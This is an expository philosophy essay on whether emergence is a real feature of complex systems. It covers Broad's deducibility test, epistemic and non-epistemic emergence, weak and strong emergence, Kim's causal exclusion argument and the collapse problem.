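# Whether emergence is a real feature of complex systems, and what it means to call a feature emergent

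## What emergence claims say, and the terms they use

In the loosest sense, a feature of a system is emergent when it depends on the system's parts but seems to be something beyond them. Philosophers, physicists and biologists have argued about emergence since the nineteenth century, and AI researchers have recently adopted the term. The central dispute is whether calling a feature emergent states a fact about the system or only reflects a gap in someone's knowledge of it.

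To call something emergent is to say that it depends on its parts but also has some autonomy from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* uses a tornado as an example. At any moment, a tornado consists of air, dust and debris, and ultimately of particles, and nothing would remain without them. But it doesn't depend on any particular grain of dust, because it stays the same tornado as it drops some material and picks up more. A meteorologist can also understand rather well how tornadoes work without knowing any particle physics.

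The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, treats dependence and autonomy as the two hallmarks of emergence, and remarks that combining them looks like calling something both transparent and opaque. The tornado has both without contradiction, because it depends on having particles in a suitable arrangement but is autonomous in that it doesn't matter which particles they are. Other cases are harder because philosophers have defined the two words in so many ways. Dependence might mean that the parts compose the whole, cause its features, or fix those features as a matter of law. Autonomy might mean that the whole has new causal powers, or only that its behavior is not a simple sum. Calling a feature emergent therefore conveys little unless the speaker specifies which kinds of dependence and autonomy they mean.

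### States, ensembles and supervenience

Four coins in a row can illustrate most of the technical terms. A microstate is a complete specification of a system's parts, such as heads, tails, tails, heads. A macrostate is a coarser description that many microstates can share. For example, six arrangements fit "two heads". A coarse-graining is the rule that assigns each microstate to a macrostate. The rule "count the heads" sorts the sixteen possible arrangements into five macrostates, with one, four, six, four and one members. The rule "look only at the first coin" would sort them into two macrostates of eight.

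The state space is the set of all states the system could be in under a given description. For the coins, it is the set of sixteen arrangements. One system can have several state spaces. Lawhead (2015), in *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems*, gives the example of a living brain, whose states a scientist might describe in terms of neuron activity, molecular positions, or Newtonian mechanics.

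An ensemble is the set of states a system may occupy, with their probabilities where these are defined. For four fair coins, the ensemble contains all sixteen arrangements, each with probability one in sixteen. If we rig the first two coins so that they always show the same face, the ensemble contains only eight arrangements, but the state space still has sixteen because the description has not changed. A constraint is a restriction, like this one, on which states a system can occupy or which transitions it can make.

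Supervenience is the relation in which higher-level features cannot differ unless lower-level features also differ. The number of heads supervenes on the coins, because the number cannot change unless at least one coin turns over. But the coins can change without changing the number. If four coins show heads, tails, tails, heads, turning them all over still leaves two heads.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a stricter version in 1984. A family of properties A strongly supervenes on a family B if, necessarily, anything that has a property F from A also has some property G from B, and, necessarily, anything that has G has F. If F is "two heads", G can be any one of the six arrangements with two heads. This necessity can be stronger or weaker. With the coins it is absolute, since no change in the laws of nature could give that row three heads. With consciousness, many philosophers suspect a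 weaker necessity, in which the laws of our world tie each brain state to an experience, but under other laws the same brain state might come with no experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of modest kinds of emergence usually claim absolute necessity, while defenders of radical kinds usually claim only necessity under the laws of our world. Both camps can therefore accept supervenience, so showing that a feature supervenes on the parts does not decide between them.

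### Mill, Lewes and Broad's test

John Stuart Mill described the idea of emergence before it had that name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* recounts that in *A System of Logic* (1843), he distinguished two ways in which causes act together. In the mechanical way, the joint effect is the sum of what each cause would have done alone, as when two forces push on one body. In the chemical way, the joint effect is not such a sum. For example, zinc and hydrogen chloride react to form zinc chloride and hydrogen, and zinc chloride has properties that neither starting substance has. In 1875, G. H. Lewes called effects of the first kind "resultant" and effects of the second kind "emergent". An object's weight is resultant because it is the sum of the weights of its parts.

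The definition of emergence that later writers argue over comes from Broad's *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). Broad considers wholes made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. All such wholes share certain characteristic properties, and A, B and C can also occur in other arrangements. The properties are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other kinds of whole.

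A mechanist, in Broad's sense, rejects only the claim about deduction. Both sides agree that the parts determine what the whole is like. Broad writes that the properties of silver chloride are "completely determined" by those of silver and chlorine, meaning that the compound has them whenever the two elements are combined in the right way. But there may be no general law from which those properties follow. Someone who has never seen a clock can work out how one behaves, because the rules for springs and wheels also hold outside clocks. As far as anyone knew in 1925, the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to study samples of it.

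Broad argues that explaining a whole always requires two independent pieces of information: how the parts behave separately, and the law by which those behaviors combine. Even when the behaviors simply add up, somebody had to discover that they do. Two taps that each deliver a known flow will not necessarily fill a tank at the sum of the two rates, since they may draw on the same pipe and slow each other down. Emergence, then, is the case where the law of combination is specific to one kind of whole and does not follow from anything more general.

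That is a claim about which laws the world contains. Yet the definition depends on what somebody could deduce, which concerns knowledge. Broad tried to remove human limitations from the definition by imagining a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If silver chloride is emergent, even the archangel needs a sample to learn its properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the failure of deduction as a consequence of the world's brute laws, which seems right as a reading of Broad.

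Broad's archangel is hypothetical, so the only evidence available in 1925 was that actual chemists had failed to make the deduction. That failure was just as good evidence that nobody had found the right theory yet, and in chemistry this turned out to be the explanation. From the late 1920s quantum mechanics began to account for chemical bonding, and the case for emergence in chemistry collapsed. Broad had allowed for this (the phrase "so far as we know" runs through the chapter), so the episode does not refute his definition. But it shows how easily people can mistake ignorance for a discovery when they use a test of knowledge in place of a condition on the world. Much of the later confusion starts with this substitution. Later writers kept the idea of non-deducibility but changed who does the deducing, what they start from and how they may go about it.

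### Observers, fundamentality and time

People often confuse three questions about an emergent feature, but answering one does not settle the others. The questions are whether the feature is relative to an observer, whether it is fundamental, and whether it holds at a given time or arises over time.

Chalmers and Bedau disagree about whether emergence depends on observers, though they use much the same examples. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) included a note from 1990 which says that "Emergence is a psychological property", because people apply the word to whatever they find interesting and hard to deduce. The note's first example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule and produce elaborate moving patterns. Bedau uses the same grid but holds that emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them. If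 a new Newton discovered a shortcut for calculating the patterns, that would change which properties people think are emergent, but not which properties are emergent. Bedau does accept that emergence is relative to a choice of levels, but that is different from being relative to what people know. Similarly, "two heads" makes sense only under a rule for counting, but given the rule, whether the row of coins has two heads doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge.

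On one common account, something is fundamental if it belongs to the smallest set of things on which everything else depends. A tornado is not fundamental in this sense, because its particles, their arrangement and the laws they obey together determine that it exists. It still has effects, such as tearing the roof off a barn.

*Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Jessica Wilson, 2024) gives the most developed account of how something can be real and have effects without adding to the fundamental inventory of the world. In Wilson's thin sense, a power is a contribution that a feature can make to bringing about an effect. Thirst, for example, can make a person reach for a drink. The brain state that underlies the thirst on that occasion can do this too, along with many other things. Thirst has only some of the brain state's powers, so the two are distinct features. Because thirst has no powers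 that the brain state lacks, it is compatible with causal closure, the thesis that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Thirst also seems to be the right thing to mention in an explanation, since the person would still have reached for the drink if the underlying brain state had been slightly different.

The philosopher Alyssa Ney objects that none of this rules out a deflationary reading, on which "thirst" is just a convenient abstraction from brain states. Wilson agrees, but replies that higher-level features appear to be real, so the skeptic needs a reason to dismiss that appearance. Her reply will not persuade someone who strongly prefers theories that posit few things. Still, the skeptic cannot conclude that higher-level features are unreal because they are not fundamental without assuming that only fundamental things are real, and that assumption would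 make cells, tables and tornadoes unreal too. The most serious attempt to give the skeptic a better argument is Kim's, which holds that lower-level causes leave nothing for higher-level features to cause.

Something can also be fundamental without being surprising. Suppose that basic laws link brain states to experiences, as Chalmers believes. Once scientists had learned those laws, they could predict experiences routinely and no one would be surprised, but the laws would be just as fundamental as before.

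Philosophers call emergence diachronic when it happens over time, as in Mill's chemical case, where substances come together and something new results. They call it synchronic when a whole has its properties whenever it has its arrangement, as in Broad's definition. The biologist C. Lloyd Morgan, whose Gifford Lectures made emergence a theme of evolution, stressed the "incoming of the new" and gave as examples the advent of life, of mind and of reflective thought. Wilson instead builds dependence at a single time into the definition. Being new in history is a weak requirement. The first object to weigh exactly some number of grams had a property that nothing had had before, but its weight was still the sum of the weights of its parts.

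### What different authors mean by "weak" and "strong"

Nearly everyone now divides emergence into weak and strong kinds, but authors define these terms differently. Besides the four already introduced, the table includes the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, who holds in *A mathematical theory of strong emergence using multiscale variety* (2004) that emergent properties belong to ensembles and not to individual states.

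| Author | "Weak" | "Strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Bedau | Derivable from the facts about the parts, but only by simulation | Supervenes on the parts, with irreducible causal powers |
| Wilson | Has some of the powers of its base and no others | Has at least one power that its base lacks |
| Chalmers | Unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level | Not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level |
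| Bar-Yam | Left undefined in the paper's abstract | Found neither in the parts nor in the interactions between them |
| Lawhead | Only seems independent of the parts, because the deduction is hard | Supervenience on the parts fails; Lawhead recasts this as a constraint |

The definitions differ enough that writers can seem to disagree when they don't. Bedau calls strong emergence scientifically irrelevant and Bar-Yam calls it scientifically meaningful, but they use the term differently. Bedau means brute causal powers that arise inexplicably with certain wholes. Bar-Yam's simple example is a string of bits that includes a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones among the other bits is odd or even. Any computer can store such a string, and explaining it requires no new physics.

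The relation between the two columns also varies from one account to another. For Bedau nothing can be both weakly and strongly emergent, whereas for Chalmers a strongly emergent phenomenon will probably be weakly emergent too, since what nobody can deduce tends to be unexpected. Bedau, Wilson and Chalmers all let strongly emergent features supervene on the parts, at least as a matter of natural law, but Lawhead defines strong emergence by the failure of that supervenience.

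From here on, weak emergence means emergence that is compatible with the physical facts fixing everything else, and strong emergence means emergence that adds fundamentally new powers or laws at the level of the whole, unless an author's name is attached to the term. This is close to Wilson's usage. Neither definition involves knowledge, so we need a second pair of terms. Emergence is epistemic if it holds only relative to what some observer knows, expects or can compute, and non-epistemic if it would hold whatever any observer knew or could compute.

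### The unlimited observer

A claim is non-epistemic if it would still be true when made by an observer with unlimited knowledge and computing power, and epistemic if it would not. Broad's archangel is an early version of this observer. Chalmers has a "Laplacean superbeing" and Bedau a "Laplacian supercalculator", both named after the French mathematician Laplace, who imagined an intellect able to calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. Broad used a different test, whether such a being could deduce the whole from the parts. The two tests can give different answers because a claim can still be true when the observer can deduce everything.

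Someone who says that a tornado's path was unexpected is describing epistemic emergence, because the statement would be false if the unlimited observer made it. The claim that the tornado kept its shape while its dust was replaced is non-epistemic, because the observer, who has followed every grain, would say so too. That claim does not involve new powers or laws. The test is for identifying what a claim is about, not whether it is true, so the claim that silver chloride obeys a law of its own is also non-epistemic. It was about the world, although it was wrong.

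Bedau's weak emergence is meant to hold even for a supercalculator. Such a machine would work so fast that its answers looked instantaneous, but on Bedau's account it would still have to go through every step.

The test works only if "unexpected" means unexpected by the speaker, because an unlimited observer could still truthfully report that the forecasters were surprised, which is a fact about the forecasters. Unlimited knowledge also does not remove the choice of a coarse-graining. An observer who knows the face of every coin still has to decide whether to count heads or look only at the first coin. A claim can therefore depend on how somebody chose to describe the system even when it does not depend on anyone's ignorance.

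## Emergence as surprise or missing knowledge

Many scientists and philosophers think that all emergence is epistemic. On their view, calling a feature emergent means only that an observer finds it surprising or lacks a theory that would explain it. A related objection is that calling a feature emergent does nothing to explain it. People often conflate the two objections, though the second could be right even if the first is wrong.

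### A test based on surprise

The most literal version comes from artificial life, a field that builds programs and robots with lifelike behavior. So many researchers were reporting "emergent behavior" that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test to certify it, inspired by Turing's test for intelligence. A designer builds a system by describing local interactions in one language. An observer who fully understands the design then describes the running system's global behavior in another language. The behavior is emergent if the observer is surprised because the link between the two descriptions is not obvious. The observer must still be surprised after some thought, since people are easily surprised.

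Langton's ant, a simulated creature on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. For about ten thousand steps it leaves a mostly irregular pattern. Then it falls into a 104-step cycle that repeats forever, building a diagonal "highway" across the grid.

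One wall-following robot has a routine for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls, but it never senses whether it is keeping a constant distance from the wall. The AI researcher Luc Steels called its wall-following emergent because describing the behavior takes a category that descriptions of the two routines do not need. Ronald and colleagues agree that the behavior and the routines are described in different languages, but they reject the label "emergent" because anyone who knows the routines can easily work out what the robot will do.

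The most revealing case Ronald and colleagues discuss is a 1987 simulation of a flock of birds. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbors, steers toward their average heading and moves toward their average position. The flock parts around an obstacle and reunites behind it. They say that this was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer is, because computer graphics has made the technique too familiar to surprise anyone. The three rules still produce the same flocking and only the audience has changed, so emergence in this sense is epistemic.

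It can still be useful to know that a machine's engineers can't fully explain its behavior. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to develop a garbage-collecting robot. The robot picks up 72% of the litter, and the engineer cannot fully explain how. Ronald and Sipper recommend especially strict testing before a company sells such a product, which seems sensible, since someone who can't explain a device will struggle to predict where it will fail. They also write that emergence "subsides" as engineers come to understand a process.

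This doesn't show that emergence in general depends on the observer, because Ronald and colleagues put surprise into their definition and apply it only to artificial systems. If anything, the flocking example is evidence against generalizing from their test. Even after flocking stopped being surprising, describing a flock still took different terms from describing one bird's rules, so Steels could have called the flocking emergent in both years.

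### Emergence relative to a theory

In *Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948) set surprise aside and treat an emergent feature as one that nobody can explain from information about the parts. They argue that calling a feature emergent means nothing until the speaker has specified three things.

Whether a feature is emergent depends partly on what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. It also depends on which attributes of the parts are allowed as information. If complete knowledge of hydrogen includes the fact that it forms a transparent liquid with oxygen, then water's transparency follows trivially and nothing is ever emergent. If the information leaves out all relations between the parts, then even the voltage of a set of batteries is emergent, because it depends on how the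 batteries are connected.

Anyone who calls a feature emergent also has to say which theory is available. For example, a solution of sarcolactic acid, a form of lactic acid, rotates the plane of polarized light. Chemists can predict this from the arrangement of four different atoms or groups around one carbon atom, but only if their theory includes a law that connects such an arrangement with the rotation. Even predicting a water molecule's weight by adding the weights of its atoms requires a law. That law is an empirical generalization, and relativity shows that it is not exactly true.

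Hempel and Oppenheim therefore define emergence relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G. A characteristic W of an object is emergent in this sense if its occurrence does not follow, by means of T, from a description of the object's Pt-parts in terms of all the attributes in G. They conclude that emergence is "not an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena" and only indicates the scope of our knowledge at a given time, so a characteristic that is emergent now may not be emergent later.

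The definition alone does not support that conclusion. Once T, Pt and G are fixed, whether W follows from them is a question of logic and does not depend on what anyone knows. Emergence depends on knowledge here only because Hempel and Oppenheim let T be whatever theory scientists currently have. If T were instead the complete true theory of how the parts behave everywhere outside this kind of whole, a feature that still did not follow would be emergent in roughly Broad's sense, and no later discovery would change that.

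Hempel and Oppenheim reject any such absolute notion, partly because they think its defenders forget that every prediction needs a theory. That doesn't seem fair to Broad, who insisted on laws of composition even for simple sums. Hempel and Oppenheim also say that the absolute notion encourages "an attitude of resignation" that stifles research. Perhaps it does, and that is a reason to be careful with the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

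Their historical counterexample is better. Broad had written that chemists must study samples of a compound to learn its properties. But in 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict the properties of an unknown element and several of its compounds, and chemists discovered that element, germanium, in 1886. So people can sometimes know what a substance will be like before anyone has a sample. However, Mendeleev predicted germanium's properties from its resemblance to other elements, not from the parts of its atoms, since nobody in 1871 knew that atoms had parts. His prediction therefore leaves open whether anyone could deduce the properties of a whole from its parts.

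### Whether the word explains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, raised the worry about resignation again in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He mainly objects to offering "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as an explanation. He argues that someone who accepts this sentence can make no new predictions and knows nothing more about how minds work, and that the sentence is just as informative if you delete "emergent" or replace it with "magical". He accepts saying that one thing "emerges from" another when a specific model follows. But he complains that the usual definition, on which high-level behavior arises from many low-level interactions, covers everything larger than a quark.

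Several readers replied that they had only ever used the word as a description, and that it does rule something out. A traffic jam on a highway, for example, may come from a crash ahead or, with no crash, from many drivers braking in response to each other. Calling the jam emergent tells a listener that it is the second kind. The word can also help prevent a bad inference, such as the argument that no collection of logic gates could understand Chinese because no single gate does.

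A commenter on *Is Emergence Magic?* (2025), a later reply to the essay, accuses Yudkowsky of attacking careless versions of the idea and ignoring its leading proponents. The commenter recalls an exchange in which a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, and Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism are emergent too. Another reader answered him well by pointing out that a lump of metal that doesn't superconduct is made of smaller pieces that don't either, so the lump has nothing the pieces lack.

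Yudkowsky is right that calling something emergent does not explain it, but that is a different criticism from saying that emergence is subjective. A doctor who learns that a disease is hereditary still doesn't know which gene is responsible or what it does, but she has learned a fact about the disease that rules out some causes. Calling something emergent could be informative in the same way. Yudkowsky seems to have seen the difference between these criticisms, because he asked one defender of the word whether it described the thing itself or a perspective on it, and if a perspective, whether it expressed ignorance or knowledge.

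### The argument from deducibility

The strongest case for subjectivity does not depend on how people happen to use the word. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The facts about a system's parts fix all the other facts about the system.
2. So an unlimited observer who knew the facts about the parts could deduce all the others.
3. So someone who calls a feature emergent can only be reporting an inability to make the deduction.

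The first step is a claim of supervenience. The facts about the parts have to include how the parts are arranged and how they interact, or the batteries would be a counterexample. Most defenders of emergence accept the claim, at least given the laws of our world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin against strong emergence. He wrote in 1992 that "there is not a scintilla of evidence" for fundamentally new forces or powers in complex systems. Consciousness is the hardest case for the supervenience claim, but there is little reason to reject it for tornadoes, flocks and traffic jams.

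The second step does not follow from the first as easily as it seems to. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in online notes on emergent properties, points out that if a high-level feature supervenes on low-level ones, it is a function of them, meaning that each complete low-level state goes with exactly one high-level value. But a function can exist without anyone having a way to compute it. Hempel and Oppenheim saw another difficulty, that biology uses terms that do not occur in physics. Nobody can deduce a statement about digestion, for example, from statements about particles without something to connect the two vocabularies.

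Sometimes a definition makes the connection. "Two heads" means that exactly two coins show heads, so anyone who knows the definition and how each coin landed can work out whether there are two heads. But if the connection is a brute law that ties brain states to experiences, the observer can deduce the experiences only by already knowing the kind of law that a strong emergentist believes in, so the deduction is no evidence against strong emergence. The second step is therefore safe only where definitions and the laws governing the parts are enough for the deduction, as they appear to be for flocks and tornadoes.

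Even if the first two steps hold for such a system, the third does not follow. Neither premise is about what is real, so the argument needs a further assumption, that a feature is not a real feature of the whole if someone can deduce it from the parts. This is hard to believe. An unlimited observer could deduce from the ant's rules that it will build a highway, but this means deducing that the highway will exist. Similarly, an engineer can calculate a brick wall's weight from the bricks, and no one thinks the wall therefore lacks a weight.

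The argument succeeds against people who define an emergent feature as one that nobody could deduce even in principle. They have to give up the ant and the flock as examples. But it doesn't affect other definitions. Shalizi, a self-described reductionist, proposes that one set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other set and can be predicted more efficiently, with efficiency defined using information theory. By this definition, thermodynamics emerges from statistical mechanics, at least for a simple gas. The definition requires the high-level variables to be a function of the low-level ones, so deducing them doesn't rule out emergence.

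### What happened to chemistry

The history of chemistry looks like good evidence that we call features emergent only because we don't yet know how to explain them. Soon after Broad used silver chloride as an example of emergence, quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonding. McLaughlin argued that this scientific progress ended British Emergentism, the tradition from Mill to Broad, and that the tradition had made no philosophical mistake.

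*The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (Hilbert and Sartenaer, 2025) disputes this history and describes a long series of philosophical attacks. In 1926, for example, Stephen Pepper argued that emergent features must either be reducible to their physical basis or be completely independent of it. Other critics asked why Broad thought that people could know the laws of motion without experiments but not the laws of chemistry. Samuel Alexander, another member of the tradition, had advised investigators to accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", since they admit no explanation. The logical empiricists, who wanted testable claims and a unified science, found that advice intolerable. Hilbert and Sartenaer add that interest in emergence revived in the 1960s and 1970s, as logical empiricism declined. The timing fits their account but is weak evidence for it, because from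 the 1970s on the study of complex systems gave philosophers a new reason to be interested in emergence.

The explanation of chemical bonding seriously undermines Broad's claim that each compound needs a law of its own. More generally, as Shalizi points out, we can say only that a feature may be underivable, because nobody has deduced it yet.

But explaining bonding with quantum mechanics did not change the properties of silver chloride, which still barely dissolves in water. In Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, chemical properties became less emergent as the available theory improved, although the compounds stayed the same. Someone who thinks that emergent features are real features of wholes, but not that they must be underivable, can accept this history without changing their mind.

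It is also unclear how completely chemistry has been derived from quantum mechanics. *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* (Scerri 2024) discusses a long-standing problem about molecules that contain the same atoms in different structures. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, both contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Physicists calculate a molecule's possible states from its Hamiltonian, which represents the energies of its particles and their interactions. The two molecules have the same Hamiltonian, so a chemist can't distinguish them from the Hamiltonian alone. Chemists usually treat the nuclei as fixed in place and then calculate what the electrons do, so they assume much of the structure that they would need to derive.

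The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry takes molecular structure to be strongly emergent. Critics reply that the calculations idealize the molecule, so the gap may come from the idealization. The example does not threaten supervenience, since the nuclei of the two molecules are arranged differently. It resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's batteries, where the answer depends on whether the starting information includes relations between the parts. Broad's experience is a reason to be cautious about Hendry's conclusion.

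### Why add anything to the inventory?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry*, someone could use a successful reduction of chemistry to argue that chemical entities do not exist. The argument would probably also rely on parsimony, the principle that we should not believe in more things than we need. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the objection, defenders of weak emergence already grant that physics fixes every other fact, so they have no reason to add cells, cats and desires to the inventory of the world. A skeptic can say that these words refer to types of arrangement of physical things, and that statements using them are often true, without believing in anything further. Some defenders of strong emergence also raise this objection, because they think only new powers would justify a longer inventory.

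The usual reply appeals to the success of the higher-level sciences. Biologists have found stable kinds of things, such as cells, and laws that predict how they behave, and nobody can replace those laws with descriptions of particles. If we should believe electrons exist because physics needs them in its explanations, the same reasoning applies to cells in biology. The skeptic answers that we need biology only because our minds are too limited to follow the particles, and that our limitations are no guide to what exists.

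This answer fails because biological generalizations don't hold only for limited observers. An unlimited observer who followed every particle in a dividing cell would still find that the cell had become two, and that cells with very different particles divide in similar ways. The observer wouldn't need the generalization to make predictions, but it would still be true. The skeptic nearly concedes this by describing higher-level phenomena as coarse-grained patterns in the physical world, since such patterns don't depend on anyone's ignorance.

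The remaining dispute is about how to count what exists. Parsimony is a good reason not to count a cell as something extra alongside its particles. It is a much weaker reason to deny that the particles make up a cell, because anyone who accepts the facts about the particles must also accept what follows from them. The skeptic would have a stronger case if a feature had to have effects of its own to be real. Kim argued that the physical causes leave nothing more for such a feature to cause.

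## Emergent properties as causes, and the argument that they have no work to do

Many philosophers think that a property is real only if it affects what happens. They call this idea Alexander's Dictum, after Samuel Alexander, and usually put it as "to be is to have causal powers". The idea is attractive because we find out about most things through their effects. We can see cells through a microscope, for example, only because they affect light. Kim wrote in 2006 that properties without causal powers "would be of no interest to anyone".

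The dictum may be too strong, since numbers might exist without causing anything. But Wilson (2024), in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, points out that we can reject the dictum and still expect scientific properties to have effects. The laws of chemistry, biology and psychology mostly describe what causes what, and people know from experience that hunger makes them look for food. Someone who believes in emergent properties of this kind therefore needs them to have effects.

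### Kim's exclusion argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses five premises to reconstruct Kim's argument that emergent properties have nothing left to cause. Suppose someone feels thirsty and reaches for a glass of water.

1. Dependence: whenever someone is thirsty, they are in some brain state that guarantees the thirst, at least under our laws of nature.
2. Reality: thirst is real.
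3. Efficacy: thirst causes things, such as reaching for a glass.
4. Distinctness: the thirst is not identical to the brain state.
5. Causal closure: every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

The arm's movement is a physical effect, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state. The brain state makes motor neurons fire, which makes muscles contract and moves the hand toward the glass. But by efficacy, the thirst also causes the movement. Since the thirst is not the brain state, the movement has two distinct causes.

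The problem of two causes also arises if thirst has only mental effects. Suppose the thirst makes the person remember a cold drink. Because mental states depend on brain states, some later brain state guarantees the memory, and the brain state underlying the thirst is enough to cause that later state. The earlier brain state therefore brings about the memory, so both it and the thirst cause the memory.

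Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough, as when two stones hit a window together and each would have broken it alone. This happens occasionally, but Kim's premises seem to imply that it happens every time anyone acts on a desire. Kim found that unbelievable, so he gave up distinctness.

The argument also needs the assumption that an event with several sufficient causes is always overdetermined, unless one of the causes produced another. Bennett (2024) states this assumption separately in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*. Without it, the premises show only that the reach has two causes, not that it is overdetermined like the broken window.

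Some philosophers escape the argument by giving up reality or efficacy. Eliminativists deny that thirst exists, while epiphenomenalists accept that it exists but deny that it causes anything. Epiphenomenalism implies that thirst never causes people to say they are thirsty, which is hard to believe. Neither view helps someone who wants emergent properties to be causes, because neither gives thirst a causal role.

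### Reducing a property to its role

Kim's own solution is functional reduction, which starts by defining a property by its causal role. Thirst, for example, might be the property of being in some state that a lack of water tends to cause and that tends to make people drink. Scientists then find out which physical state plays that role in a particular creature, and how. After that, no question remains about what the thirst adds, because being thirsty on that occasion is just being in a state that plays the role.

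*Demystifying emergence* (Yates, 2016) connects this view with Kim's causal inheritance principle, which holds that each instance of such a property inherits its causal powers from the physical state that realizes it on that occasion. Different states might realize thirst in a person and in an octopus. Kim concluded that thirst in general is as causally varied as the states that realize it, and so cannot appear in a scientific law.

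Functional reduction may not work for everything. The way thirst feels does not seem to be a causal role, so finding the state that plays thirst's causal role may leave the feeling unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kim among the philosophers who have expressed sympathy for epiphenomenalism about such qualities. If epiphenomenalism is right, these qualities are distinct from the physical but have no effects.

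### New powers and the evidence for them

Strong emergentists deny causal closure, so they can hold that thirst is distinct from the brain state and has effects of its own. On their view, thirst could make a neuron fire when the physical causes alone would not have been enough. This view is at least coherent. The basic equations of quantum mechanics take forces or energies as inputs and don't determine which forces exist. Physicists have also added fundamental forces before, such as the weak nuclear force, to explain observations that the known forces could not.

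The question is therefore whether there is any evidence for new forces in complex systems. McLaughlin found none in 1992 and has not changed his mind. *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence* (McLaughlin 2024) adds an argument from quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics. In this theory, fields interact directly only at single points in space and time. A force that only a whole configuration of particles could exert would act across a region, so discovering one would refute the theory. The theory has been extremely successful, and brains fall well within the range of conditions it covers.

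Wilson replies that physicists have worked on versions of quantum field theory without this restriction since the 1940s. She also quotes the physicist Sean Carroll, whose work McLaughlin relies on. Carroll concedes that particle experiments typically involve only a few particles at a time, so they don't necessarily rule out laws that apply only to large collections. The claim that particles in a brain obey the same laws as particles in a rock is an extrapolation.

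Wilson is right about that, but the extrapolation is reasonable, and a gap in the experiments is not evidence that something fills it. Her positive evidence is that we experience ourselves as choosing freely, in a way she thinks requires strong emergence. It is hard to see how we could tell from this experience whether a new force is acting in the brain, since ordinary neural activity might feel the same. McLaughlin also points out that if complex configurations of particles did exert a new force, it might just be another physical force and have nothing to do with the will.

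Physicists have observed quantum entanglement, so it may look like better evidence. The separate states of two entangled particles do not fix the state of the pair, so some facts about the pair do not supervene on facts about each particle alone. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this involves no fundamentally new power, because the pair has only correlated values of properties, such as spin, that the particles have anyway. Entanglement is a good reason not to assume that the parts taken separately always fix the whole, but it doesn't show that thirst can move an arm in a way that physics cannot explain.

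### The collapse problem

If scientists discovered an unexpected power in a complex system, the power might still belong to the system's parts. Elanor Taylor calls this the collapse problem, and *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem* (Fritzman 2024) explains it with an example from Broad. Suppose common salt's ability to dissolve in water is strongly emergent. Sodium then has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine, and chlorine has a matching property. If a complete description of the two elements includes these properties, anyone who has it can deduce that salt dissolves in water. Hempel and Oppenheim's example of water's transparency raises the same difficulty.

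Umut Baysan and Wilson offer several replies. They suggest that the parts have the power only indirectly, as preconditions for the whole, which has it directly. They also suggest that a power counts as new if it depends on a fundamental interaction outside some specified set, such as the set physicists already recognize. Taylor doubts that anyone can draw these distinctions without already assuming that strong emergence exists. Fritzman also considers the reply that some properties belong to things only jointly. For example, Whitehead and Russell wrote *Principia Mathematica* together, but it isn't true of either man that he wrote it. Sodium and chlorine may likewise have the property of forming salt only jointly.

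Fritzman expects these disputes to end in a stalemate and defends strong emergence in another way. To deduce everything that sodium and chlorine can form, an observer would have to know how they behave under all possible conditions. Chemists have used very high pressure, for example, to make compounds with three chlorine atoms for each sodium atom, or three sodium for each chlorine. Fritzman argues that covering every possible relation between all kinds of components would take more information than the universe contains and more time than it has existed, and concludes that strong emergence is everywhere.

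This defense shows at most that no physically possible observer could make all the deductions, which is epistemic emergence. The question was whether salt has a causal power beyond those included in physics, and the defense doesn't show that it does.

The collapse problem is also less damaging than it seems, because it concerns whether a power belongs to the whole or to its parts, and the same laws are true either way. Suppose salt obeyed a law of its own. A physicist could describe that law as revealing a hidden power of sodium, but would still need the law, because sodium would show the power only in the presence of chlorine. Strong emergentists might have to stop attributing the power to the whole, but they would still be right that the laws for simpler systems were not enough. However, they have no actual example of such a law.

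### Sharing powers with the parts

Wilson's answer to Kim relies on her idea that thirst has some of the brain state's powers and no others. When thirst makes someone reach for a glass, it does so through the very same power that the brain state has, not a similar one. Bennett compares this to a race won by a woman named Inez García-Johnson. The García family and the Johnson family can both say that one of them won, but the race had only one winner.

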